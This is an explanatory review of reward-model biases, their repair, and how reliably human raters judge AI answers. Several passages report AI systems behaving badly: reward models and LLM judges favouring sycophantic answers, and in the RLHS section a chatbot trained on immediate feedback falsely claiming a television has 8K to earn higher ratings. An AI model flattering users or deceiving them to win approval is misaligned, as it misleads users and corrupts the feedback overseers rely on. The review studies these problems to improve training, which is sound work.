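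A reward model can pick up a preference for formatting from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example with bold type or lists from a preference dataset. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one marked as preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%, and its preference for bold type rose from 57.5% to 88%. Even 0.14% raised the preference for lists to 71.5%.

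This setup made the bias unusually easy to learn. The answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, the formatted answer was always marked as better, and the rest of the data contained no counterexamples. Ordinary ratings are much less consistent, so the experiment shows how sensitive reward models can be, but it doesn't measure how biased a typical dataset makes them.

Zhang and colleagues also used the biased reward models to train language models, which then formatted their answers more heavily. The increase was larger with online methods, which keep scoring the model's newest answers during training. This is what the amplification argument predicts, since formatting is easier to change than quality.

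### What happens when only one cue changes?

To compare people with reward models directly, Bharadwaj and colleagues built counterfactual pairs of answers for five cues: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the cue, then rewrote that version to remove the cue. The researchers compared the two rewrites and discarded the original. Rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, and this method puts some of those changes into both versions.

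For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Paid raters judged the pairs for four of the cues. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those prompts were about research on language processing. Four reward models and three LLM judges also evaluated the pairs. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

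The table shows how often people and the reward models favored the version with more of the cue. It leaves out pairs without a clear human majority.

| Cue | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About 90% | 90% |
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | Less often than the reward models | 61% |

Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between an answer having more of a cue and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The signs differ, so the reward model was not just exaggerating these people's preferences.

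People and reward models agreed most about structure, choosing differently in only 13% of pairs. This is partly because lists were so popular. Two judges who each independently picked the structured answer 90% of the time would disagree on about 18% of pairs. People and reward models disagreed most about jargon and vagueness, in over 50% of pairs. For jargon, independent choices at the rates in the table would produce disagreement in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' scores did not help predict which answer people would choose.

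Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers treat these labels as human choices, but language models helped generate parts of the collection, so human raters may not be responsible for the whole imbalance.

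The reward models split nearly evenly on jargon, which is closer to this training data than to people's choices between the rewritten versions. In ordinary answers, technical words often come with more precise information, so raters may choose those answers for the information. In the rewritten pairs, only the words are supposed to change, and people mostly chose the plain version. A reward model that hasn't learned to separate the words from the information will reward jargon in both cases.

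Length fits the same explanation. Raters tend to favor longer answers in ordinary comparisons, but here they usually rejected answers lengthened with padding. This suggests that much of their usual preference for longer answers is a preference for additional content. The task may also have encouraged careful reading, because raters had to justify their choices in writing and the researchers refused submissions without enough detail.

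### How far can small samples and rewrites be trusted?

About 90 usable pairs per cue are too few to detect a mild preference for flattery, but enough to show that people disliked padding and jargon in these pairs. Majority voting also exaggerates mild preferences. If each rater independently chose the padded version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it only 34% of the time.

Individual judgments were noisy too. On the paper's measure of agreement, the raters scored 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three people choosing between two answers at random would score 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. So some of the disagreement between people and reward models on these cues must come from inconsistent human labels, and even a model that perfectly copied the average rater would disagree with many of those labels.

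The rewrites are also more extreme than most real answers. In one example, a sentence about healthy blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A rater who rejects this might still welcome an ordinary medical term. The vagueness pairs may also differ in structure, because the vague answer in the published example is a series of labeled points. A reward model that gives structured answers higher scores would favor that answer even if vagueness had no effect on its scores. Artificial pairs can show that a reward model responds to a cue, but the size of the effect may be different in ordinary answers.

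### Newer reward models have different biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one on questions with known answers. For math problems, they compared a wrong solution with a correct one that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). The older model was much better at picking the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several of the newer models did worse on the padded ones, because their developers had overcorrected when curating the training data to remove the preference for length.

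All five reward models penalized uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it.

The five reward models were also sycophantic. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's answer on 24% to 63% of these questions.

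Two other biases were new. Scores depended on where the correct choice appeared in a list of options, and accuracy varied by 2 to 28 percentage points as a result. Scores also rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some of those models.

### Repairing a reward model

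One fix is to add training pairs in which the rejected answer has the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward models on the rewritten pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on a general benchmark. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, the only two cues for which the change was statistically significant.

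Disagreement about structure rose slightly, from 12.6% to 17.3%. The added pairs always trained the reward model to penalize the cue, which is wrong for a cue people like. The improvements may also be partly specific to this test, because similar rewriting instructions produced the new training pairs and the test pairs. A reward model could have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon.

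Removing biased data has had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked well for Stack Exchange, where the trained model wrote shorter answers that the LLM judges preferred. In the RLCD data, however, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold type or lists, which removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. They got better results by training the reward model to produce separate scores for quality and formatting.

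Other methods edit a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues find the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes, for example, padded answers from concise ones, and subtract it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

Here h is the list of numbers the reward model uses to represent an answer just before scoring it, and p is the direction, scaled to length 1. This method reduced the biases about length and uncertainty, and in some models the bias about option order. It could not remove sycophancy without also making the reward models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right.

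Two other 2026 methods adjust for several cues at once. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, identify the neurons most closely correlated with five cues, less than 2% of all neurons, and hold them at their typical values. In one reward model, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, and barely fell on pairs where the better answer did. A simple length penalty raised accuracy on the first kind of pair to 51.3% but lowered it more on the second, a trade-off the neuron method mostly avoided, largely by correcting less.

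*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate correction for each cue, then applies the corrections for the cues that most affect scores in a new dataset. Across five reward models, combining several corrections raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on Arena votes in which style conflicted with the user's preference, but it only raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, about chance.

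The repair also reduced how much answers lengthened during training. One language model's answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the repaired one. An LLM judge scored these shorter answers higher for quality and lower for sycophancy.

### Does fixing one bias create another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one cue from the reward can push training toward another. They trained a small language model with a penalty for length:

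new reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

Raising λ from 0 to 8 cut average length from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy, as the chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

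It is less certain that training increased confidence because it was a new way to earn reward. Hedges add words, so a length penalty discourages them directly. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a difficult question, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. Sycophancy did not change significantly, so the penalty did not strengthen every other bias. A developer who checked only length would have judged the penalty a success despite the increased confidence and lost accuracy.

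Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set, because training produces new answers that the set doesn't contain. For example, one published correction for length cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole set of answers. But among answers to the same prompt, which compete during training, all four recent reward models then favored shorter answers.

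None of the 30 repairs that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, including one of their own, came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. They recommend using the repaired reward model to select answers or train at least two different language models, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy in the results. The main training results for BIASREDUCER partly meet this recommendation, since they cover quality, verbosity and sycophancy but not confidence.

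### Which biases come from raters?

Reward models most clearly copy raters in their preference for lists. People favored structured answers in both the training data and the rewritten pairs, and reward models did so at about the same rate. The preference for length also comes from raters, but reward models favor even padded answers that people tend to reject.

The evidence is mixed on whether reward models copy their bias toward confident answers from raters. Crowdworkers gave cautious answers the lowest ratings and overlooked errors in assertive ones, so reward models could have learned from such raters to penalize hedging. Persuasion research predicts this bias in raters who can't check the facts. But reward models that ranked a correct answer above a wrong one sometimes reversed the ranking when the correct answer was hedged. An inability to tell which answer was right doesn't explain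 these reversals.

How closely models match people on sycophancy depends on which people and models are compared. Paid raters judging someone else's conversation chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and so did the reward models in the same experiment. The LLM judges chose it 75–85% of the time. The judges may have learned this preference from users, who reward agreement with their own views, or from other parts of their training.

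Raters' biases don't account for every difference between reward models. Three of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained the same way but started from different language models. They favored the user's wrong answer on 24%, 31% and 43% of the questions they could otherwise answer. The questions differed slightly between models, and one model was much smaller than the other two, but the starting model probably contributed to the differences.

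Psychology is even less help in explaining biases about the order of options or the style of particular language models. Arena's voters favor the answer on the left, but these reward models score one answer at a time, so that habit can't explain a bias about options listed within the text. Familiarity could lead raters to favor a language model whose phrasing they know, but it doesn't explain why reward models penalize some styles. More careful ratings might weaken the preference for unjustified confidence, but would probably do little about these two biases.

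## Do pay, accountability and instructions make raters judge more carefully?

Paying people for accurate judgments makes them work more slowly, but it has done little to make them more accurate or less swayed by repetition. Asking people, when they first read a claim, whether it is true works better, at least against repetition. Only some forms of accountability help, and screening for consistent raters may select people who rely on the same cue every time.

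Persuasion researchers attribute reliance on superficial cues to a lack of motivation or ability to judge carefully. Pay, accountability and instructions mostly address motivation, so they should help most where raters could find an error if they tried.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, recruited 321 people on a university campus. Participants saw 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged those and 60 new ones as true or false, knowing that half were false. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. A second group had 5 cents at stake on each answer, and a third got no bonus.

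Participants answered "true" for 63% of the repeated statements and 51% of the new ones. The bonus did not significantly change this gap (p = 0.13), and each group got 51–53% of the answers right. Participants offered a bonus took longer, about 4.3 seconds per judgment instead of 3.8. In an unplanned comparison, the gap was 12.1 percentage points with a bonus and 13.4 without one, a small difference that was only just significant.

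Extra effort could hardly have helped these participants, because the statements were obscure, such as the claim that the first windmills were built in Persia. At 52% accuracy, someone in the best-paid group would earn a bonus of only about 50 cents. The experiment therefore shows that money doesn't make up for missing knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about raters who could look up the answer.

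Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) describes a similar result from Nadia Brashier and David Rand, who offered a $1 bonus for accuracy. Repeated reminders of the bonus did not reduce the effect of repetition, and analytical thinkers responded to the money no more than others did. However, the incentive was weak because the bonus depended on one randomly chosen judgment out of 16.

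In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on people checking AI output. Instead of choosing between answers, these raters looked up whether single sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate, and some could earn an extra hour's pay by getting at least 80% right. On the 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was least sure about, raters were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.30), though the bonus again seemed to slow people down.

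The bonus may have helped on the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, which people also found harder. Accuracy on these rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but this is a borderline result (p = 0.049) among many comparisons. Practice seems to have made a larger difference, since raters from the same pool later reached 74.1% on the 280 sentences without being offered a bonus.

Clear instructions may also matter more than money, because annotators who don't know what counts as an error can't find more errors by trying harder. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports 85.6% accuracy among annotators who had complete rules, 76.8% among those with incomplete rules and 74.9% among those with only general standards. An accuracy bonus added about 2 percentage points.

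Paying a bonus for accurate preference ratings requires a measure of accuracy, and any bias in that measure will affect what raters learn to do. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes paying a bonus to annotators who correctly answer every golden question (a check item with a known answer, mixed in with the ordinary items). To assess the annotators' other work, the researchers used pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice more than a 90% chance. An annotator who shared the reward model's bias toward lists could therefore score well without reading closely.

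### What kind of accountability helps?

Accountability here means expecting to have to justify a judgment to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on when it reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. People are most likely to examine their thinking if they learn about the accountability before they form an opinion, don't know their audience's views, and expect questions about how they reached the judgment. People who know the audience's views can simply agree with them, and people who have already taken a position may look for ways to defend it.

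In a Government Executive interview (2017), Tetlock added that people need to respect the audience, and said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The table applies these conditions to rating work.

| Condition | What a rating project could do | What would work against it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters don't know the reviewer's views | Hide the reviewer's choice and other raters' choices until the rating is final | Paying raters to match the majority |
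| The reviewer cares how raters decided | Ask which claims the rater checked, and how | Marking only whether the final choice was right |
| Raters know before they judge | Say in advance that a reviewer may ask about any rating | Announcing an audit after the work is done |
| Raters have no earlier judgment to defend | Let raters correct a rating without penalty | Counting every change of mind as an error |

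Paying raters to match the majority is especially risky. If most raters favor long answers, a rater can often match them by choosing the longer answer without reading either one.

A project can give raters clear criteria, such as how heavily to penalize a factual error, without revealing which answer the reviewer prefers.

These suggestions rest on research about other kinds of judgment, and accountability may do little to reduce the effect of familiarity. *Untersuchungen zur zeitlichen Stabilität und zur Vermeidbarkeit der Wahrheitsillusion* (Calio, 2019), a German dissertation on whether people can avoid the illusory truth effect, describes a 1994 experiment by Lawrence Boehm. Boehm told half the participants that they would have to justify their answers to a group of peers, and found no change in the effect of repetition. Having to answer a reviewer's questions should help more when raters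 can look up the claims in an AI answer.

### Should raters judge truth before preference?

Judging whether a statement is true on first reading can prevent repetition from making it more believable later. *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) reports four experiments in which people rated statements for truth when they first saw them. This removed the later effect of repetition, but only when people had relevant knowledge, such as enough to reject the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. According to the British Psychological Society, rating truth first gave no protection against obscure falsehoods, such as that Garfield was the twenty-first US president.

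In the first experiment of *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 people read claims about products and later rated those claims as truer than new ones. In the second, 519 other people rated the truth of each claim as they first read it. They later rated old and new claims about equally true, even though the brands were fictional and nobody could have known the facts. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remembered their first verdict and relied on it instead of on how easy the claim was to read.

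Someone who mistakenly rated a claim as true the first time may just remember that rating and give it again. Repetition then has no effect, but the mistake remains. The protection against repetition can also wear off. Earlier research found that the effect returned after a week, though this is less of a concern for raters who compare two answers within minutes.

In two experiments with 575 people in total, Calvillo and Smelter (2020) found that prior exposure to a news headline had less effect on how accurate people later judged it to be if they had rated its accuracy when they first saw it (*An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*).

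Warnings also help, but their content seems to matter. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found that telling people half the statements were false reduced the effect of repetition, but only if they were told before first reading the statements. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave a similar warning beforehand and still found a clear effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis found no detectable benefit from such general warnings.

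Calio instead told half of the 167 participants about the illusion itself and asked them to avoid it, after they had read the statements but before they judged them. Repetition still had an effect of 0.27 standard deviations among those warned and 0.57 among the others, even though the experiment also offered €30 prizes for accuracy. The warning made people rely less on ease of reading but did not help them recall more facts. It made no notable difference for difficult false statements, where people would most have needed help.

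Instructions can also target cues other than repetition. Calio recounts that Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh told some participants to judge sayings by their content and ignore their "poetic quality". These participants no longer rated rhyming sayings as more accurate than non-rhyming versions. Guidelines for raters could name a cue and explain how it misleads. But raters told to ignore length might overcorrect and penalize answers that are long because they are complete, so it would be safer to tell them to ignore repetition and padding.

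These results give some support to asking raters "Is it true?" before "Which do you prefer?" Raters would judge the main claims in each answer as they read, before length and tone had shaped their overall impression. Scoring accuracy on the same form as preference doesn't guarantee that order, because raters' overall impression can influence their accuracy scores (the halo effect). Asking about truth first should work best for claims that raters know something about. For other claims, they would need an option such as "can't tell", or they might commit to a guess and then favor the answer that agrees with it.

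Participants in these experiments didn't choose between AI answers, so the results don't show that the order changes preferences. The experiments also mainly tested repetition, which probably influences ratings less than length does. Researchers could test the order directly by randomly assigning it to raters, planting an error in one answer of each pair, and recording how often raters preferred the accurate answer.

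### What can written reasons show?

Many projects ask raters to explain their choices, both to make them think and to let a reviewer check their reasoning. But people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, which is called choice blindness. In the original experiments, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues secretly swapped photographs of faces people had chosen for photographs of faces they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often explained in detail why they preferred the rejected face.

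In Wu's experiment, raters of AI answers did not point out 91% of the swaps, but their written reasons were more mixed. Only 21% of the 200 explanations clearly drew on the answer the rater had rejected. Another 34.5% described the answer the rater had actually chosen, although the page displayed the other one. A further 35.5% were too vague to trace to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". In the remaining 9%, the rater pointed out the swap.

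At least a third of the explanations therefore contained real information about the original choice. A reviewer would have trouble identifying them, because explanations from unnoticed swaps were about as long as ordinary ones and took about as much time to write. Swaps were also harder to spot than they would be in many rating jobs, because the explanation page showed only one answer.

Wu concludes that raters partly construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting preferences they already had. If so, the way a project asks for a rating would affect what the rater prefers. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, which would also meet Lerner and Tetlock's condition that people think about justifying a judgment before they make it. Wu did not test this suggestion, and a rater who names accuracy as a criterion may still fail to check whether an answer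 is accurate.

Unreliable ratings can also strengthen a reward model's preference for length. Wu randomly reversed some of the choices in HH-RLHF and trained small reward models on the altered data. Reversing 10% of the choices lowered one model's accuracy on new pairs by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer might not notice. With 30% reversed, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

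The reversals were random, so they did not favor longer answers. The reward model apparently relied more on length as the choices became less informative about other qualities. If larger reward models behave the same way, careless raters could worsen length bias even without preferring long answers themselves.

### Does consistency show care?

If raters can't be made more careful, a project can try to remove the careless ones. This requires knowing who gave each rating, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include rater IDs.

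Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested the effect of screening on PluriHarms, in which about 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

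A value well below 1 means that someone rated prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts chosen at random. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, and a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

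The choice of raters clearly affects the verdicts, but it is less clear that screening improved them. The study had no independent measure of harm to show which group was right. When the researchers simulated panels of five raters, keeping only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Some change is inevitable when the two halves have different standards. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such screening produces better reward models.

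The measure can also penalize careful reading. Suppose two people rate five prompts about weapons, ranging from a history question to a request for bomb-making instructions. One reads each prompt and gives ratings of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which have a variance of 1,000. The other gives 90 to anything that mentions a weapon, so the variance is 0. If random sets of each person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, the careful reader scores 1 for inconsistency and the other scores 0, so screening would favor the person who responded only to the topic.

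Showing people the same item twice avoids this problem, because any difference between the two ratings must come from the rater or the circumstances. In PRISM, one participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

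But a rater can also make the same choice twice by relying on the same cue both times. In the earlier invented example, the careful rater chose the better, shorter answer 73% of the time. If that rater compared the same two answers twice and decided independently each time, the choices would match about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If a rater looked only at length and picked the longer answer 98% of the time, the choices would match 96% of the time.

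*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring annotators by their self-consistency and using the result to set bonuses. It avoids comparing annotators with an expert, for the good reason that people can reasonably prefer different answers. Checking consistency can expose annotators who choose at random, but a bonus for consistency would also reward those who always choose the longer answer.

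Selecting raters by their personal traits also seems unpromising. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, political views and psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation in consistency. Susceptibility to repetition is hard to screen for. When Calio measured it twice in the same people, the two results were barely correlated (0.04 in one experiment and 0.12 in another, using simple difference scores). Attitudes to AI may be more useful for selecting raters who correct a model's work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people with less favorable views of AI were more accurate at this task because they left fewer of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

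A check would be more informative if raters couldn't pass it by relying on a cue such as length. A project could plant a factual error in one answer of each check pair, choosing the longer answer for half the pairs and the shorter answer for the rest. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be right on only half of these pairs, while one who finds the errors would be right on nearly all of them. Both would pass if the accurate answer were always longer.

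## Do evidence, assistance and narrower questions help raters judge content?

Raters who can't check an answer have little to go on except cues, however motivated they are. Source passages help people tell true claims from false ones, and AI-written critiques help them find flaws they would have missed. But a convincing explanation of a wrong verdict can make people less accurate than they would be with no help. Narrower questions make the task clearer but don't give raters knowledge they lack.

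### Separate ratings, rubrics and single sentences

To say which of two answers is better, a rater has to judge qualities such as accuracy and clarity, then decide how much each one matters. A project can instead ask raters to score each quality separately and combine the scores using fixed weights. It can also ask narrower questions, such as whether an answer meets each item in a rubric, whether it breaks a given rule, or whether a single sentence in it is true.

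McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, show why an overall rating can be hard to give. OpenAI contractors rated critiques of computer code. One critique might identify a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another might raise only two minor complaints. The researchers therefore asked separately whether each critique covered all the severe problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, and whether it invented problems or nitpicked. Contractors agreed with each other more when they could check the critiques against a description of a known bug.

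Without such a reference, people can disagree even about narrow questions. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters marked students' written answers one criterion at a time. They reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 5 of 31 criteria for economics tasks and 32 of 72 for medical ones, though they agreed more about overall performance. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with the majority view of human annotators. The judges agreed with the majority 78–84% of the time on whether a response addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on a more subjective criterion, "Clear Execution".

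Expertise may help raters apply subjective criteria. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts agreed closely on how well emotional-support replies soothed the user (κ = 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that combining ratings by Pareto dominance reduced agreement between people and LLM judges. Under this strict rule, an answer wins only if it is at least as good as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

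Fixed weights don't correct for the halo effect. Suppose a project gives accuracy 80% of the weight and style 20%. Answer A deserves 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for style, while answer B deserves 6 and 8. A should win by 7.2 to 6.4. But if a rater's accuracy score reflects 70% accuracy and 30% style, A gets 6.8 for accuracy and B gets 6.6, so B wins by 6.9 to 6.2. Asking only about errors doesn't prevent the halo effect either. When Hosking and colleagues asked raters to look for errors, the raters still reported fewer in assertive answers.

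Single sentences can be hard to judge as well. Jain and colleagues had 475 people go online to research sentences from Gemini's answers, which took about two and a half minutes per sentence. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%, while an AI fact-checker reached 87.7%. Raters who judge one sentence at a time also miss anything the answer leaves out.

### Source passages or AI explanations?

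*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of help. Eighty crowdworkers, 16 in each of five groups, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check.

The table separates the claims on which ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict (78% of the full set) from those on which it was wrong.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
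|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, and explanations raised it to 74%. People took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those with no help, because they used the explanation itself as a cue. Many wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

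By these figures, explanations would produce more correct judgments than passages if the model were right more than about 70% of the time. If p is the model's accuracy, 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) exceeds 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p) above that point. Passages may still be better for training, because people who read the same wrong explanation tended to make the same mistake, and averaging their judgments wouldn't remove it.

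Showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to be misled by wrong explanations, but also less accurate when a single explanation would have been right. ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. For example, when prompted to support a claim that Joe Torre ranks third in career wins among baseball managers, it repeated the ranking as fact, although he ranks fifth.

Jain and colleagues also found that evidence helped people more when it came without a verdict. They accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict when more than 62% of its repeated attempts agreed, and left the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. On those, majority verdicts from unassisted people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Combining the two raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

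The researchers then tested ten forms of help on the uncertain sentences. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and reasoning. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, bringing combined accuracy to 91.3%. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed a verdict most strongly made them less accurate.

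Reading evidence also takes time. At two and a half minutes per claim, checking two answers with ten claims each would take 50 minutes, and some raters have only five minutes. Time and experience aren't always enough, either. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did, partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

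### A display of how well sources support an answer

Provenance Density, a display from September 2026, shows how many of a text's claims have support and names the sources. Such a summary would be quicker to read than the evidence itself. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested the display with 81 people, who each rated the truth of three short texts from 0 to 10. One text had no label, one had a label disclosing AI authorship, and one had the display.

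| Shown with the text | Average rating of true texts | Average rating of fabricated texts |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| AI label | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Provenance Density | 8.1 | 3.9 |

The researchers set the display by hand so that it was always correct. The experiment therefore shows that people believe the display, but not whether they would notice if it were wrong. The topics also differed between conditions, and the only fabricated text shown with the display was about matcha.

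The automatic version is much less reliable. Its score is

D = (1 − P) × tanh(E / 5)

where E adds up the support that websites give each claim, with extra credit for several sources on one claim, and P is the share of pairs among five generated answers that contradict each other. In a test on 200 answers, an accurate answer had only about a 54% chance of scoring higher than one that an LLM judge had marked as false.

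The formula also adds up support instead of averaging it. Four claims that each have full support from two trusted sites would score 0.95 if the generated answers agreed. Adding four unsupported claims would not lower E. An answer containing a falsehood could therefore get a high score if it also contained enough easily checked facts, and a longer answer has room for more of them.

### Rating advice after seeing its consequences

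For some advice, the best evidence is what happens when a person follows it. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K, and the shopper becomes 90% sure that it does. The purchase now seems worth 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1), so the shopper may rate this chatbot above an honest one that says nothing in the shop is suitable. When the television arrives without 8K, the honest chatbot looks better, because the purchase was worth −1 and buying nothing would have been worth 0.

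In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on hindsight feedback, given after a simulated outcome. A language model, rather than people, supplied both kinds of feedback. Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the chatbots and rated it from 1 to 5. Those who bought something found out whether it met their requirement, and then everyone rated their chatbot again.

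| Chatbot's training | First rating | Second rating | Average value of the decision | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People at first rated the two chatbots almost the same, even though one led to much worse decisions. Seeing the outcome gave them the information they had lacked.

The outcomes simulated in training may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot still can't gain by distorting them, because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. The method is harder to apply when consequences take years to appear or depend heavily on luck. It also helps little with a history question, where the user may never act on the answer.

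### AI-written critiques

A critique can point raters to a flaw, which is usually easier to check than to find. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find problems in summaries, some of which contained a deliberately hidden flaw. People who saw up to eight AI critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without critiques, and both groups took about the same time. People who saw critiques also didn't accept noticeably more bad criticism. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

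Critiques helped less clearly when people compared two answers, as raters usually do. Saunders and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with a group of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the gains from AI critiques were small and could be due to chance. This measure may understate the benefit, because someone who catches an error that the group missed is counted as wrong.

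McAleese and colleagues trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, using code in which contractors had planted bugs. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model's own.

They also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had already reported a problem. About three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so a rater who trusted them all would mark down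 many good answers.

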